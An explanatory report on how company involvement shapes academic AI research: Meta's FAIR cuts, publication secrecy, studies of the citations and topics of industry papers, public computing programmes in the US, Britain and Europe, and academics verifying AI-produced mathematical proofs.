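On 22 October 2025, Meta confirmed that it was cutting about 600 jobs in FAIR, AI products and AI infrastructure. It spared TBD Lab, a newer group that works on the company's large language models, and continued to hire for it, according to *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (Virginia Business, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some of FAIR's senior directors lost their jobs.

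Meta had promised $72 billion of AI investment that year, so it was not short of money. Fortune (2025) quotes a memo in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Quick decisions help a team racing to finish a product more than they help basic research, and Meta chose to protect the group closest to its products.

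LeCun confirmed in November that he was leaving Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reported that Meta would partner with his new company. He had publicly disagreed with the industry's focus on larger language models, arguing that they would not by themselves lead to human-level AI. The company, AMI Labs, works on systems that learn by observing and acting in the physical world, according to Fortune (2025).

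The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts a *Financial Times* interview in which LeCun also admitted that the benchmark results Meta published for its Llama 4 model were misleading and described a wave of departures from the AI division. He was leaving to start a company with a different approach, so he had an interest in making Meta's approach look bad. His admission about Llama 4 is more convincing because it reflects badly on a company where he was chief AI scientist.

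Meta did not say how many of the 600 cuts were at FAIR, so the effect on the lab's work with universities is hard to estimate. The departure of senior directors may matter more than the total, because partnerships often depend on individuals. LeCun still links a company and a university. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs and professor at New York University. Any papers he writes with his students will still count as joint, but with a start-up instead of Meta.

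### The arguments over secrecy

Companies give both safety and competition as reasons for withholding research. OpenAI cited both when it published its GPT-4 report in March 2023 without the model's size, training data or training method. Besiroglu and colleagues accept that companies have reason to worry about misuse and their reputations, but argue that public research into a model's weaknesses is more likely to make it safe than keeping them secret.

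Both arguments have some force, depending on the information being withheld. Publishing instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon could directly cause harm. A model's parameter count is mainly useful to competitors, so safety is a weak reason for hiding it. Besiroglu and colleagues also point out that academic labs may withhold a model that people could misuse.

The companies' critics worry most about research that a company would rather not see published. In 2020, Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with several others on the risks of large language models. Google asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She refused to do either without an explanation and left the company that December. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The paper came out in 2021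 with no author listed under Google, so a count of joint papers would miss it, even though people from Google and a university wrote it together.

Besiroglu and colleagues use the case to argue that academics, especially those with permanent posts, are better placed than company staff to criticise large models. But academics need access to the models to do this, which gives companies some control over outside research as well. Stan wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside groups that test their models publish (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Both companies were worried about trade secrets.

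Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

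## How company involvement affects what is studied and cited

A university researcher who works with a company usually gains computing power, data and engineers, and gives up some choice over what to study. Both effects are hard to measure because companies tend to choose partners whose papers would attract citations anyway.

### One researcher, two teams

Researchers with posts at both a university and a company offer a way around this problem, because many write papers with both in the same year. In 2018 Joelle Pineau, who worked at McGill University and Facebook's AI lab, published a study of deep reinforcement learning with industry colleagues. She published papers on cancer treatment in mice and on a smart wheelchair with university colleagues alone. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) compared citations to the two kinds of paper for 3,965 researchers with dual affiliations.

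These invented figures show why it helps to compare researchers only with themselves.

| | Papers with university team | Citations each | Papers with company team | Citations each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor A | 1 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| Professor B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Each professor's papers with the company get about a third more citations than the same professor's university papers. The overall gap is much larger, with an average of 32.8 citations for company papers and 8.4 for university papers, because Professor A, whose papers are cited often with or without the company, writes most of the company papers.

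Yue's regression makes the same correction:

citations = f(β × company share + researcher-year effect + other controls)

The company share is the proportion of a paper's author affiliations that are companies. The researcher-year effect is a separate constant for each researcher in each year, which accounts for talent, reputation and current interests. The other controls cover the university and the team's size and experience. Yue divided each paper's five-year citation count by the average for papers from the same field and year.

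At top AI conferences, papers with a company affiliation averaged 115 citations, about 200% more than the average of 38 for papers without one. Among the papers of dual-affiliated researchers, the gap was 71%. With all the controls, a paper with only company affiliations had between 12% and 44% more field-weighted citations than one with no company affiliations, depending on the statistical method. The 12% estimate is the better guide to a typical paper because its method gives little weight to a few hugely cited papers. For a joint paper with half its affiliations at companies, the same estimates imply a gain of about 6% to 20%.

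The citation gain from company involvement was largest among the most successful papers. Company involvement made a paper 54% more likely to be in the top 5% by citations, whereas an equal boost to every paper would have made this about 22% more likely. The gain was also larger at companies that published more. It was about 14% at a company with average output, and one standard deviation more output added about 20 percentage points. More than 20 companies besides Google, mostly large technology firms, also contributed to the result.

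When they worked with company teams, the same researchers were also about half as likely to write papers in medicine and a quarter as likely to write papers in biochemistry, while computer science papers became more common.

Yue explains these results with a model in which a university researcher picks the project with the highest scientific value and a company researcher picks the one with the highest commercial value. The company's resources multiply the scientific value of its project. Suppose a project on medical scans has a scientific value of 10, one on speech recognition 8 and one on ranking advertisements 3, and the company's resources double the result. If the company prefers the advertising project, its paper has a scientific value of 6, less than the 10 of the university's paper on medical scans. If the company prefers speech recognition, its paper has a value of 16. Breakthroughs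 should therefore be most common where commercial and scientific interests overlap.

The design controls for differences between people but not between ideas. A professor may take some ideas to the company and others to the university, so Yue calls the main result a conditional correlation. Papers with at least one earlier co-author are more likely to continue existing work, and restricting the sample to them lowered the estimate only slightly, from 12.5% to 10.8%. Yue also argues that professors would take their best ideas to a company only if its resources improved them. This overlooks the possibility that companies want work on subjects that are becoming popular, which attract citations with or without company resources.

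A company that blocked its weaker papers would also raise its average citations per paper. Yue thinks companies are more likely to hold back commercially valuable papers than weak ones, and DeepMind's later delays to "strategic" papers fit that view.

### Citations and online attention to company papers

Studies that compare papers by different people find much larger gaps. Färber and Tampakis sorted AI papers published from 2012 onwards into about 72,000 academic-only, 3,800 joint and 1,500 company-only papers. They did the same for five leading AI conferences and for electrical engineering, and also looked at online attention, using a score that weights newspaper articles above blog posts and blog posts above tweets.

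| | Academic-only | Joint | Company-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citations, all AI papers | 17 | 70 | 84 |
| Average citations, five AI conferences | 24 | 38 | 80 |
| Median citations, five AI conferences | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Average citations, electrical engineering | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Average online attention score, AI papers | 12 | 13 | 29 |
| Median online attention score, AI papers | 3 | 3 | 3 |

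A few famous papers produce most of the lead that company-only papers have in average citations. At the five conferences, the median company-only paper had no more citations than the median academic one. Leaving out Google cut the company-only average from 84 to 41, and leaving out the three most prolific companies cut it to 24. Joint papers have a smaller average lead, but it is more widespread, since their median is also higher than that of academic papers.

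The electrical engineering results suggest that companies have an advantage specific to AI. Färber and Tampakis give talent, computing power and private data as possible explanations but do not choose between them.

They also argue that company papers are probably of higher quality, assuming these papers are not much less plausible or original than academic ones. That assumption is doubtful, because later work measured originality and found it lower in company papers.

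### Company funding without company authors

A company can fund a paper that none of its staff helped write, as Google often did through gifts to professors. A paper by a company's own researchers may list no funder, because they are paid salaries rather than grants. Studies of funding and studies of co-authorship therefore cover different but overlapping sets of papers.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* uses the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 to identify their funders. Technology companies funded about a tenth of the papers, which is a lower bound because authors sometimes forget to mention support.

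| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit bodies only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The median citation count for company-funded papers is almost double that for publicly funded ones, so a few famous papers don't explain the gap. But companies can choose professors who already have many citations, and the comparison does not hold the author constant as Yue's does. Funding type also predicts little about any particular paper. The study reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and treats this as 13.3% of the variation, but the share of variation is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

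The paper also reports that 12% of company-funded papers have high impact, against 4% of publicly funded ones, but this gap partly reflects group size. The percentages are each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. Randomly removing half the papers from a large group usually lowers its index by much less than half, so dividing by the number of papers favours small groups. The company-funded group was a fifth the size of the publicly funded one.

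The evidence that company-funded research is inward-looking is also weak. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favored their own kind even more. Company-funded papers cited slightly newer work, with references averaging 4.8 years old, compared with 5.0 years in unfunded papers.

Results based on authorship are different. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that company-only teams favoured papers by other company-only teams more than academics favoured papers by other academics. This is plausible because company researchers share colleagues, tools and problems, while a professor with a company grant still works mainly among academics.

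### Whether company research narrows the field

A field that concentrates on one method has fewer alternatives if that method has serious flaws. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) argued that companies may add to this risk because they have reason to favour methods that bring returns soon and suit their data and computers. The three researchers collected AI preprints posted on arXiv up to August 2020, used a program to group words that appeared in the same abstracts into topics, and kept 557 topics after discarding vague ones.

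They measured diversity in three ways. Let pᵢ be topic i's share of the research and dᵢⱼ the distance between topics i and j, which is large when papers rarely combine them.

- Balance measures how evenly research is spread across topics. One version adds up the squares of the shares, Σ pᵢ², which is higher when research is more concentrated.
- The Rao-Stirling index, Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics, is high when research is spread across topics that differ from one another.
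- Weitzman's measure adds up distances between topics and ignores how much research each receives.

Suppose a field divides its work 40:30:30 between images, language and symbolic logic. Images and language are close together (distance 0.2), and logic is far from both (distance 0.9). The field's Rao-Stirling index is 0.21. If the split becomes 50:45:5, the index falls to 0.09. Weitzman's measure stays the same, because people still study all three topics.

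Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Klinger and colleagues describe this as broadly consistent with narrowing, but a plateau is weaker evidence of narrowing than a fall would be. The indices also measure proportions, so researchers could be exploring more ideas than before while the proportions stayed the same.

In repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, papers with a company author were less diverse in topic than papers without one, on every version of every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, online advertising and hardware for deep learning. Papers without a company author gave more attention to health, law and ethics, and to methods other than deep learning. About 60% of the company papers also had a university author, so the result applies to joint papers as well as to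 those companies wrote alone.

It is less clear that being a company makes an organisation's research narrower. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for how much each published. Companies usually studied a narrower range of topics, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five of 18 versions of the calculation. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which may have influenced their choice of topics, or companies may have chosen to work with them because they already specialised in deep learning.

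A group that studies a narrow range of topics can still make a field more varied if others neglect those topics, as companies may have done by studying hardware. Comparing the diversity of all AI papers with that of papers without company authors would test whether companies have had this effect. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest tracking organisations and people before and after they start working with companies.

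Yue's results are partial evidence that company involvement changes what the field studies, since the same people chose different subjects when they worked with a company. But Pineau published her medical papers with her university team in the same year as her company work. If dual-affiliated professors keep up their medical work at the university and add commercial work at the company, the field loses nothing. Yue compares papers within a year, which can't show whether the company work takes time from their other research.

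In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) examined more than six million papers from 2010 to 2022 and found that only 34.5% of the companies that published AI research had published anything on its ethical, social or legal side. Leading companies generally wrote less on these subjects than leading universities and covered fewer topics, though a few matched the universities' output. Company patents seldom cited such research. Färber and Tampakis found no gap in ethics when they counted keywords, but company papers supplied only about 7% of the keywords in their study, so the larger study by Ahmed, Das and colleagues is better evidence.

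### Originality and who leads a joint paper

Liang and colleagues measured the novelty of papers at AI conferences from 1995 to 2020, scoring a paper higher if it cited combinations of sources that other papers rarely cite together. After adjusting for team size, seniority, field and year, academic-only papers scored 9.5, joint papers 2.0 and company-only papers −11.5. Joint papers were cited most and academic-only papers least.

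One study concludes that joint papers resemble company papers and lack the originality of academic ones. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026), which covers language processing research, reaches the same conclusion and also finds academic work more novel in both papers and patents. Its novelty scores do not quite support the claim about joint papers, because those papers score closer to academic-only papers than to company-only ones. Yamauchi and Katsurai compared content rather than originality and found no significant difference between joint papers and all the others at AAAI and IJCAI.

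Liang and colleagues divided 29,131 joint company-university papers by the employers of the first author and the last author, who is usually the senior researcher. Papers with company researchers as both first and last authors had the most citations. Papers with an academic last author were more novel, whether the first author worked at a company or a university. Papers with an academic first author and a company last author, which often come from internships, drew on more conventional combinations of sources. This suggests that the senior researcher's employer affects a joint paper's originality more than the first author's does.

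Unusual references are only a proxy for new ideas. A paper that applies a standard network to chest X-rays can score highly for novelty because it cites both medicine and computer science, while a paper that introduces a better network design may score poorly because it cites only earlier work on networks.

### How academics respond to industry interests

Papers show what researchers chose to study but not why. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2024), Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks in the United States, Britain and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023.

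Universities and national funders created much of the pressure to work with companies. They rewarded "impactful" research, which in practice meant applied work with outside partners, and some academics' promotion depended on arranging such partnerships. Insecure jobs added to the pressure, since people who expected to move between universities and companies needed contacts in both.

Some academics had changed their research to match what companies wanted. Others kept their subject but described it differently, or argued for a broader definition of AI that included their work. Interviewees described humanities scholars presenting themselves as AI ethics researchers because funders would pay for that. Several people worried less about company influence than about companies losing interest, and feared that exaggerated publicity would lead to disappointment.

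Relabelling is a problem for studies that detect topics from abstracts. If researchers add fashionable terms to unchanged work, a topic model may show a shift in the field that has not happened. The model may also miss real influence, because an abandoned project has no abstract.

The interviewees all belonged to networks with AI in their branding, and some joined the study through other participants. People in such networks probably have more contact with companies than most academics do, so the interviews are better evidence of how company influence works than of how common it is.

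### Separating the explanations

Company papers could attract more citations because companies provide better resources, work with stronger researchers, have names that attract readers, or choose popular topics. The studies differ in which of these explanations they can rule out.

| Study | What it holds constant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yue | Researcher, year, university, team experience | Company's resources or its name; which ideas go to the company |
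| Klinger and colleagues | Topic, year, number of institutions | Ability of the authors, resources, name |
| Liang and colleagues | Team size, seniority, field, year | Topic within the field, resources, name |
| Färber and Tampakis | Broad field and period | Ability of the authors, topic, resources, name |
| *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* | Group of conferences and period | Why a company chose to fund those authors |

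Selection of strong authors explains most of the raw gap of about 200%. When Yue compared researchers with themselves, the gap shrank to between 12% and 44%.

Topic explains only part of why papers with company authors are cited more. Klinger and colleagues estimated that these papers had about 2.5 times as many citations as others from the same year with a similar number of institutions. Controlling for detailed topic reduced the ratio to about 2.1. Their calculation does not account for the authors' ability, so most of the remaining difference probably arises because company papers tend to have more able authors.

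Online publicity probably doesn't explain why joint company-university papers are cited more than academic-only papers. In Färber and Tampakis's data, the joint papers had about four times as many citations but almost the same average online attention. A company's name could still attract readers in other ways, such as at a conference or in a literature search.

Yue found that the gain is larger at companies that publish more. Greater resources or greater visibility could explain this, since these companies have more computers and engineers, as well as better-known names and more colleagues who can cite the paper.

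Allocating computing time at random would better separate its effect on citations from the effects of talent and a company's name. A company could offer the time by lottery to equally qualified university groups and ask them not to name the company until their papers had been out for several years. If the winners' papers were cited more than the losers', neither talent nor the company's name could explain the difference. Comparing the two groups' topics would also show whether the computing time had changed what they studied.

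## How university groups now get models and computing power

A university group that lacks chips no longer has to find a company co-author. Companies give away some trained models, sell or donate access to others, and hand out computing time, and governments have built computers for researchers. None of these arrangements makes a company a co-author, so counts of joint papers don't include them.

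### Open-weight models

Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. The company has already paid for the training, and a university group only has to accept a licence.

Memory mostly determines what the group can do next. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Training it further at the usual precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, because the program also stores a correction for every parameter and running averages of past corrections.

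A method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) gets round this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Suppose one layer's weights form a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA replaces W with

W + A × B

where A is 4,096 by 16 and B is 16 by 4,096. Only A and B change during training. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of W, so one card can be enough.

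In early 2025, a team led from Stanford further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 worked solutions to hard questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about $14 at $2 per chip-hour, and the resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. The $14 excludes Alibaba's spending on the original training and the cost of generating the worked solutions, which a Google model wrote.

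Researchers who have the weights can also record what individual units do, switch them off and see what changes. But the weights don't include the training text, which companies seldom publish, so a group usually can't tell whether its test questions were in that text, or rerun the training with one thing changed. The company also decides whether there will be another version.

### Access through an interface

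University groups can pay for API access to models that companies do not release. A test of 5,000 questions, with answers averaging 2,000 tokens, produces 10 million tokens and costs $150 at an assumed price of $15 per million. Repeating the test ten times on each of six models would cost $9,000, a noticeable part of a small grant but far less than the cost of training a similar model.

Companies also subsidise access. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offered 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free use of the company's best models, and in November 2026 OpenAI raised the number to 200,000 worldwide. The researchers use the models through ChatGPT Pro, a subscription to the chatbot. It is useful for writing code or trying out a proof, but less so for controlled experiments on the model itself, because OpenAI can change the product at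 any time.

Researchers who use a model through a company's interface can't see its inner workings, and the company can end their access. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers who applied. Once a model is permanently withdrawn, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it.

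### Donated computing time

Cloud companies give researchers credits to spend on rented machines, usually after a short application. Google has offered academic staff up to $5,000 in credits, enough to run eight chips for about 13 days at $2 per chip-hour. Google also lends time on its own AI chips, called TPUs, and asks users to share their results. In 2024, Amazon announced $110 million for university research on its Trainium chips.

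A company that donates computing credits gains students who know its hardware. A group that rewrites its code for TPUs or Trainium has a reason to keep using them. The credits don't pay for the student or engineer who rewrites the code.

### Public programmes in the United States and Britain

The American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). It began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the programme is becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). Federal agencies and companies supply the machines, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is setting up a centre to coordinate them and run a national portal. Bruch (2026) reported that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will operate the centre for $35 million over five years.

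A company can supply a large part of such a programme. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised the pilot one million H100 hours, worth about $2 million at $2 an hour.

Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* reports that NAIRR has served about 900 teams and has a combined capacity of 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77×10¹⁸ operations per second. These are the best available figures, but they come from a grant-advice blog, which is a weak source. If the capacity is rated the same way as the H100's, it equals about 3,800 H100s, an average of about four per team. Researchers apply for time in monthly rounds.

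Britain owns the machines in its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which include Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips (about as fast as H100s for this purpose), and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. Access is free to researchers, small companies and public bodies, according to the *Expression of Interest* published by DSIT, the government's science department. DSIT has also paid for Zenith, another machine in Cambridge, and is looking for a host for one more.

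How much time a British group can get depends on the route:

- The Gateway route gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours for early work and has no closing date, according to FindMyMoney.App's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, a listings page.
- A 2026 open call offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, over six or twelve months, as ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* describes. The call offered no money.

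The open call had about 8 million GPU-hours to give out, according to the job site Academic Jobs, enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Companies could apply too. University groups that use the call instead of a company's computers have to fit the government's priorities. *AI open access call*, the government's guidance, lists the favoured subjects, which include materials, nuclear fusion, medicine and quantum technology.

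Startup Mag reports that in Innovator, another British route, assessors sort applications into tiers, fund the top tier first and may then choose among the middle tier partly at random. This is close to the lottery that would separate the effect of computing time from that of talent. Comparing papers by the middle tier's winners and losers would take little work, because the random choice has already been made.

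### Europe, Canada and university consortia

EuroHPC, a body set up by the European Union and its partner countries, allocates time on supercomputers across Europe. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. Researchers apply by submitting proposals, and access is free for open research. JUPITER also serves climate science, physics and other fields, so AI groups get only part of its computing time.

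Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for AI computing, some of it for companies. The country's three national AI institutes, in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton, have access to dedicated machines with hundreds of chips each. Academics apply through the body that runs the country's research computers.

Universities can also pool their money. Empire AI, in New York State, uses public funds and donations to buy machines shared by its members, which include Columbia, Cornell and the state and city university systems. Their researchers can use the machines without competing with researchers nationwide, and the Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) offers grants for projects that run on them. Universities outside a consortium don't benefit from it, and a poorer state may not find donors.

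### What one allocation buys

The largest allocation in the British open call is a useful one to compare with a frontier training run, because few public programmes give a single project more. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, each chip does about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

1.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10¹⁴ = 2×10²⁴ operations

That is 2% of a run of 10²⁶ operations, but about 1,700 times what a group with four A100s can do in four weeks. Even with no other users, Isambard-AI would need about a year and a half to finish a run of that size. A public allocation therefore won't let a university compete with the largest companies, but it allows experiments that almost no university could fund on its own.

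### Models built in the open

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab in Seattle, has shown what can be built with a budget of about that size. In November 2025 it released the OLMo 3 series, which has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 published the weights, training text, code and intermediate versions, so others can repeat or change any stage of development.

Ai2 trained the larger model on roughly 6 trillion tokens. By the formula F ≈ 6 × N × D, the main training stage took a little over 10²⁴ operations, about 1% of a frontier run. Ai2 reported that all the training, including the later stage that taught the model to reason through problems, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. That is 1.4 million chip-hours, the same as the largest British allocation, and would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This estimate leaves out salaries and the many smaller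 experiments that came first, which could easily have cost more than the final run.

OLMo 3 did about as well on mathematics as a Qwen model of the same size, but worse on tests of general and scientific knowledge. It handles only text and was well behind the best company models of its time. Its later training data included reasoning written by company models, so its makers weren't fully independent of companies either. Ai2 also has a $152 million grant for open models, about half from the NSF and half from Nvidia.

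For research, a weaker model with a complete training record can be more useful than a stronger one without it. With OLMo 3, unlike Qwen or Llama, a group can search the training text for a test question, or retrain a small version without one kind of text and measure the difference.

Some university projects train models on public supercomputers or donated computing time. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a public supercomputer, using up to 4,096 chips and text in more than 1,000 languages. Training the largest version took an estimated 6×10²⁴ operations. The Marin project at Stanford trained a 32-billion-parameter model on TPU time donated by Google, and it publicly logs its experiments, including the failures.

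These projects are hard to copy without experienced engineers. Ai2 employs them full-time, and the Swiss team could draw on a national computing centre. A department with the same computing allocation but only two doctoral students would probably waste much of it.

### Academics as checkers of company results

In 2026 companies began to produce research results, mainly in mathematics, faster than academics could check them, and then asked academics to help with the checking. The academics typically had no part in producing the results.

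In May, OpenAI announced a solution to an 80-year-old geometry problem together with comments from outside experts, Scientific American reported. The company prepared the field less carefully in October, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an internal model produced them from about 4,000 attempted problems, and "OpenAI" was the only listed author.

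About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. If a specialist needed a week to check each of the remaining 400 or so, the work would take almost nine years full-time. Three of the unformalised manuscripts had a sign error and have since been retracted, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from the Xena project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean.

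Lean code makes checking much easier, but someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the code's definition of "prime" mistakenly included every odd number, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. That proof would be correct, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture. Xena recommends a set of tests for code written by AI, and notes that nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's October release.

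After mathematicians complained, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million effort to help them evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI pledged $5 million of the total (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*, 2026).

On 26 October, OpenAI tried another approach. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it announced three more results, described them as "raw research data", and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to make sense of them. The company did not want academic credit for the discoveries, according to Pearl's *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (2026). It admitted that picking the first shepherds "necessarily shapes who gets involved first". Researchers raised the same objection and asked why OpenAI should choose the experts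 at all, according to interviews by The Verge relayed in IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026).

The physics result went to a committee of five, chaired by David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California. The result included a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically in four dimensions. Another committee member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem that the proof partly solves.

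The committee kept the proof private while it worked. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that its first task was to check that the Lean code used the standard definitions. A week later the committee published the Lean proof, after what Lausson (2026) describes in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* as weeks of frustration among mathematicians.

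On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that the proof lacked proper credit for the earlier work it relies on. They thought these problems justified a short, fixed delay before release, but that physicists as a whole should decide on any such rule. Until then they would hold nothing back, so they published the rest of OpenAI's material that day, marked as unassessed.

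The committee did what a good referee does, and it had more power than most referees because it controlled the release. But it had "neither expected nor solicited" the claim. It could read the proof, but only OpenAI had the internal model and knew how it had searched for a proof.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen describes his own experience. In 2016 he proved a result about how fast the chance of winning a certain kind of game falls when players must win many copies at once, and left a stronger version open. He always meant to return to it, and had recently tried GPT-5.5 on it without much progress. Then an OpenAI researcher sent him a proof that starts where his paper stopped. He expected to need time to digest it.

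Some university researchers still write papers with company researchers. *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger and two colleagues worked with a ChatGPT model and one of Strominger's former students, who had joined OpenAI. The physicists brought the problem, and the resulting paper had authors from universities and OpenAI.

| | Joint paper | Outside check | Own work on public machines or open weights |
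|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Both sides, in varying proportions | The company | The university group, within the funder's priorities |
| Who sees the method | University authors see at least their part | Checkers see the result, not how the model found it | The group sees its own work, but rarely how a company trained the model |
| Who gets credit | All the authors | The company for the result, the checkers for the assessment | The university group |

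If the physicists write up the Yang–Mills proof themselves, a database will probably record the paper as academic-only, even though a company's model produced the result. It would have no entry for the committee's statements.

### The argument over public computing power

The NSF argues for public computing power on the grounds that many researchers lack the tools to study fundamental questions about AI or to train students. Public funding can also support controlled comparisons, open datasets and tests of other people's models, which companies have little reason to pay for because much of the benefit goes to others. Groups with their own access to computing power can choose subjects that companies neglect and publish findings that a company would rather delay.

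Cost is the most obvious objection, but it applies only to frontier-scale runs. At the price Khandelwal and colleagues gave for H100s, the 29,000 or so needed for a 100-day frontier run would cost over $900 million. That is most of the £1 billion that the British government has committed to expanding the country's computing capacity twenty-fold in five years, according to *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025). Renting the hardware for a run the size of OLMo 3's costs about a 50th as much, and a country could pay for several a year.

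Chips also age quickly. If they keep doubling in power every two years, a new chip will be almost six times as fast as a five-year-old one. Governments take years to choose a site and build, so part of a machine's useful life is over before researchers can use it. Cambridge was already due a £36 million upgrade in the spring of 2026, according to Computer Weekly. Renting avoids the problem but costs about three times as much per hour for a machine in constant use. Old chips are still good for small experiments, which are most of what university groups run.

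The shortage of engineers may be harder to solve. Granted AI notes that the NAIRR pilot had no dedicated operations staff or support desk. The new centre will not buy machines, according to a summary of the NSF's call on the funding site GrantExec, so it can spend its money on people and software. But $7 million a year would pay for only 28 people at an assumed $250,000 each, or one for every 32 of the teams the pilot served. A company would consider that very thin staffing, and companies' pay offers make it hard for the centre to hire engineers.

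Public programmes may also help universities that are already strong. Applicants have to justify the computing time they request, which is easier after a trial run on their own cluster. The Gateway route and the partial lottery reduce this advantage, though only applications that pass a quality threshold enter the lottery. Some of the time also goes to companies. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund use Isambard-AI.

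The American programme is also vulnerable because the NSF plans to keep its permanent structure small and rely on continued partnerships with technology companies, which can stop donating chips from one year to the next. Britain pays more upfront for machines that no donor can withdraw, which is safer for research that might embarrass a company.
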